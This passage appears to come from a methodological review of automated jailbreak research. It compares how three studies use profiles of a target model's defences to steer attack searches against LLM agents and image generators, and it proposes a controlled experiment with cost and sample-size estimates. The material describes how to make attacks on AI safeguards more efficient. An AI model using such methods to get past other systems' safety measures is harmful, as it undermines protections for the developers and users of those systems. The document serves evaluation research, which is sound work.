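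The profile reduced success on one agent, GLM-5, by 5.2 points, and this loss probably isn't due to chance variation between runs. If the "±" figures in the results are standard deviations over ten runs, which isn't stated in the table, the loss is more than five times its standard error. The profile seems to have been wrong for that agent, or to have led the search to rely too heavily on one strategy.

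Profiling could still be valuable if it made results more consistent. In LoopTrap, the average spread between runs fell from 2.0 points without the profile to 1.7 with it. But spread shrinks as a success rate approaches 100%, and the higher success rates alone would account for a fall of this size. Across agents, the standard deviation of the eight success rates rose from 7.8 points without the profile to 9.2 with it, though this difference could easily be chance.

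Xu and colleagues don't say whether they probed the target model again for each of the ten runs or reused one saved profile. If they reused it, the spread across runs leaves out the variation that comes from profiling. Researchers should draw new probes for every run.

### What the profiling studies controlled for

Three studies compare a search with and without a measured profile of the target's tendencies or defences. The table shows which conditions for a fair comparison each study meets.

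| | Xu and colleagues (LoopTrap) | Liu and Lin | Yang and colleagues (MIND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes count towards the budget | Not stated; eight runs, then reused | Not stated | No separate probes |
| Same budget for every method | Yes, 20 episodes per task | Not stated | Not stated for rival attacks |
| Profile removed in an ablation | Yes, on all eight agents | On three invented personas | On one image generator |
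| Repeated runs | Ten | Three, in one comparison | Three, in the ablation |
| Same attacker model | Yes, for rivals that use one | Not stated | Not stated |
| Final judge separate from the search | No judge; success is a count of steps | Not stated | No, the search uses the same kind of detector |
| Main targets | Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking and two versions of GPT-4o (full-size and mini) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with added defences, SDXL, Wan 2.5, Seedream 5.0, Gemini 3 Pro's image model |

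LoopTrap has the best-controlled comparison, and it counts steps, which avoids disputes about the judge. Its main weakness is that it was tested on the same agents and tasks used to design its profile. Each method also gets the same number of episodes but not necessarily the same number of agent runs, because a method that succeeds on its first attempt in an episode uses fewer runs than one that needs all three.

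Liu and Lin leave out the most detail about how they ran their comparison. They use GPT-4o to conduct their own attacks but don't say which model wrote the prompts for PAIR or PAP, or how many queries any method could use. They report their method's result on GPT-4o mini without defences as 89.5% in one table and 86.9% in another. The difference is more than half the method's average lead over PAP, and because the main comparison has no repeated runs, readers can't tell how much of that lead is due to chance. Their design is stronger than LoopTrap's in one respect, because the table linking personality traits to strategies came from GPT-4, which is not one of the five main targets.

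Yang and colleagues use a small attacker model, but a vision model with 235 billion parameters interprets the images and DeepSeek-V3.2 identifies what triggered each failure. They don't say whether the rival attacks had comparable help. They also reward prompts according to a nudity detector's score and then judge success with such a detector. A search can learn to raise a detector's score without producing the requested image. When they also required the image to match the original request, success on Gemini 3 Pro's image model fell from 70.5% to 57.9%. The matching score had also guided the search, so even this stricter test isn't independent.

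Two other studies fit the table less well. Choi and colleagues used no probes, and RedEvoAgent's tool-call counts exclude the profiling runs.

None of the three studies in the table includes a model from the generation current in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. LoopTrap's newest targets are one or two generations behind. Liu and Lin's are older. Two of their five targets come from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families, and OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, the newer of the two, in May 2024.

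This could bias the results in either direction. Newer models may differ more in which attack works best, as they did when He and colleagues compared ReNeLLM and TAP, and that would make a profile more valuable. But newer models also tend to refuse more often and more uniformly, which would make a short profile harder to measure. The published gains don't show which effect is larger, so they can't be assumed to hold unchanged for current models.

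### An experiment to separate the explanations

Removing a profile from a search takes away several things at once: information about the target, general information about which attacks tend to work, and any benefit from concentrating queries or giving the attacker model more text. Comparing five versions of the same search would separate these effects.

| Version | What the search starts with |
|---|---|
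| True profile | Scores for each attack family, measured on this target |
| Another model's profile | Scores measured in the same way on a different model |
| Shuffled profile | This target's scores, assigned to families at random |
| No profile | Equal preferences, with nothing kept between requests |
| Online learning | Equal preferences at first, then a running record kept from one request to the next |

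Shuffling the profile's scores among the families removes the link between score and family but keeps the same numbers and format. The shuffled profile therefore concentrates the search just as strongly and takes up as much space in the attacker model's instructions. If the search does as well with the shuffled profile as with the true one, the gain doesn't come from knowledge of the target. Liu and Lin's version with random or fixed strategies is the closest published equivalent, but they ran it only on models to which they had assigned personas.

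The comparison needs another model's profile as well as a shuffled one, because shuffling also destroys knowledge that applies across models. If one family works best on nearly every model, the true profile will beat a shuffled one even though the tester could have copied it from any other target. Another model's profile keeps that general knowledge, so the gap between it and the true profile measures what the tester learned by probing this particular target.

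The earlier example with eight attack families shows how the results might look. The right family succeeds on 30% of queries and the others on 2%. The search uses half of its 20 queries on the family that the profile names and spreads the rest over the others. The queries used for probing are spread over many requests. Suppose the true profile names the right family 80% of the time and another model's profile names it 50% of the time.

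| Version | Names the right family | Success within 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| True profile | 80% | 89.4% |
| Another model's profile | 50% | 76.8% |
| Shuffled profile | 12.5% | 61.2% |
| No profile | – | 67.7% |

The true profile beats no profile by about 22 points, but 9 of those come from general knowledge and only 12.5 from knowledge of this target. The shuffled profile does worse than no profile because it usually sends half of the queries to a poor family, so comparing the true profile only with a shuffled one would overstate its benefit as 28 points instead of 22.

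All five versions need the same attacker model, attack families, target settings and total number of queries. The versions that don't probe this target should use the queries they save for more attacks. This comparison shows whether the profile is worth the queries needed to collect it. If the researchers record the outcome of every query, they can also compare the versions at equal numbers of attack queries, which shows whether the profile contains useful information.

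The researchers should finalize the probes and the rule that converts scores into preferences before they see the test targets or requests. They should also shuffle the requests for each repetition, since online learning does better when easy requests come first. A profile changes the mix of attack families, and judges make different errors on different families, so people should check a sample of replies from every version without knowing which version produced them.

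The number of targets is the hardest requirement to meet. If gains vary between targets as much as they did in LoopTrap, detecting an average gain of 4.5 points would take about 13 targets, and detecting 2 points would take almost 60. Both figures assume the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They are rough because LoopTrap is a different kind of attack and was tested on only eight targets.

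An experiment with 15 targets, 200 requests, three repetitions and up to 20 queries per request would use at most 900,000 queries for all five versions, plus the probes. At the 4.4 cents per query calculated earlier for Fable 5.2, those queries would cost about $40,000, or less if some targets are open-weight models or many searches succeed early. A large developer or public testing institute could afford this, but many academic groups would need to use mostly open-weight targets.

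The comparison with online learning needs results from each stage of the test, because a profile should help most on the first few requests, before the online version has learned anything. If the online version catches up after ten requests, profiling is worthwhile only for short tests or for targets where early successes are very rare. If it never catches up, the probes must provide information about the target that attacks alone don't.
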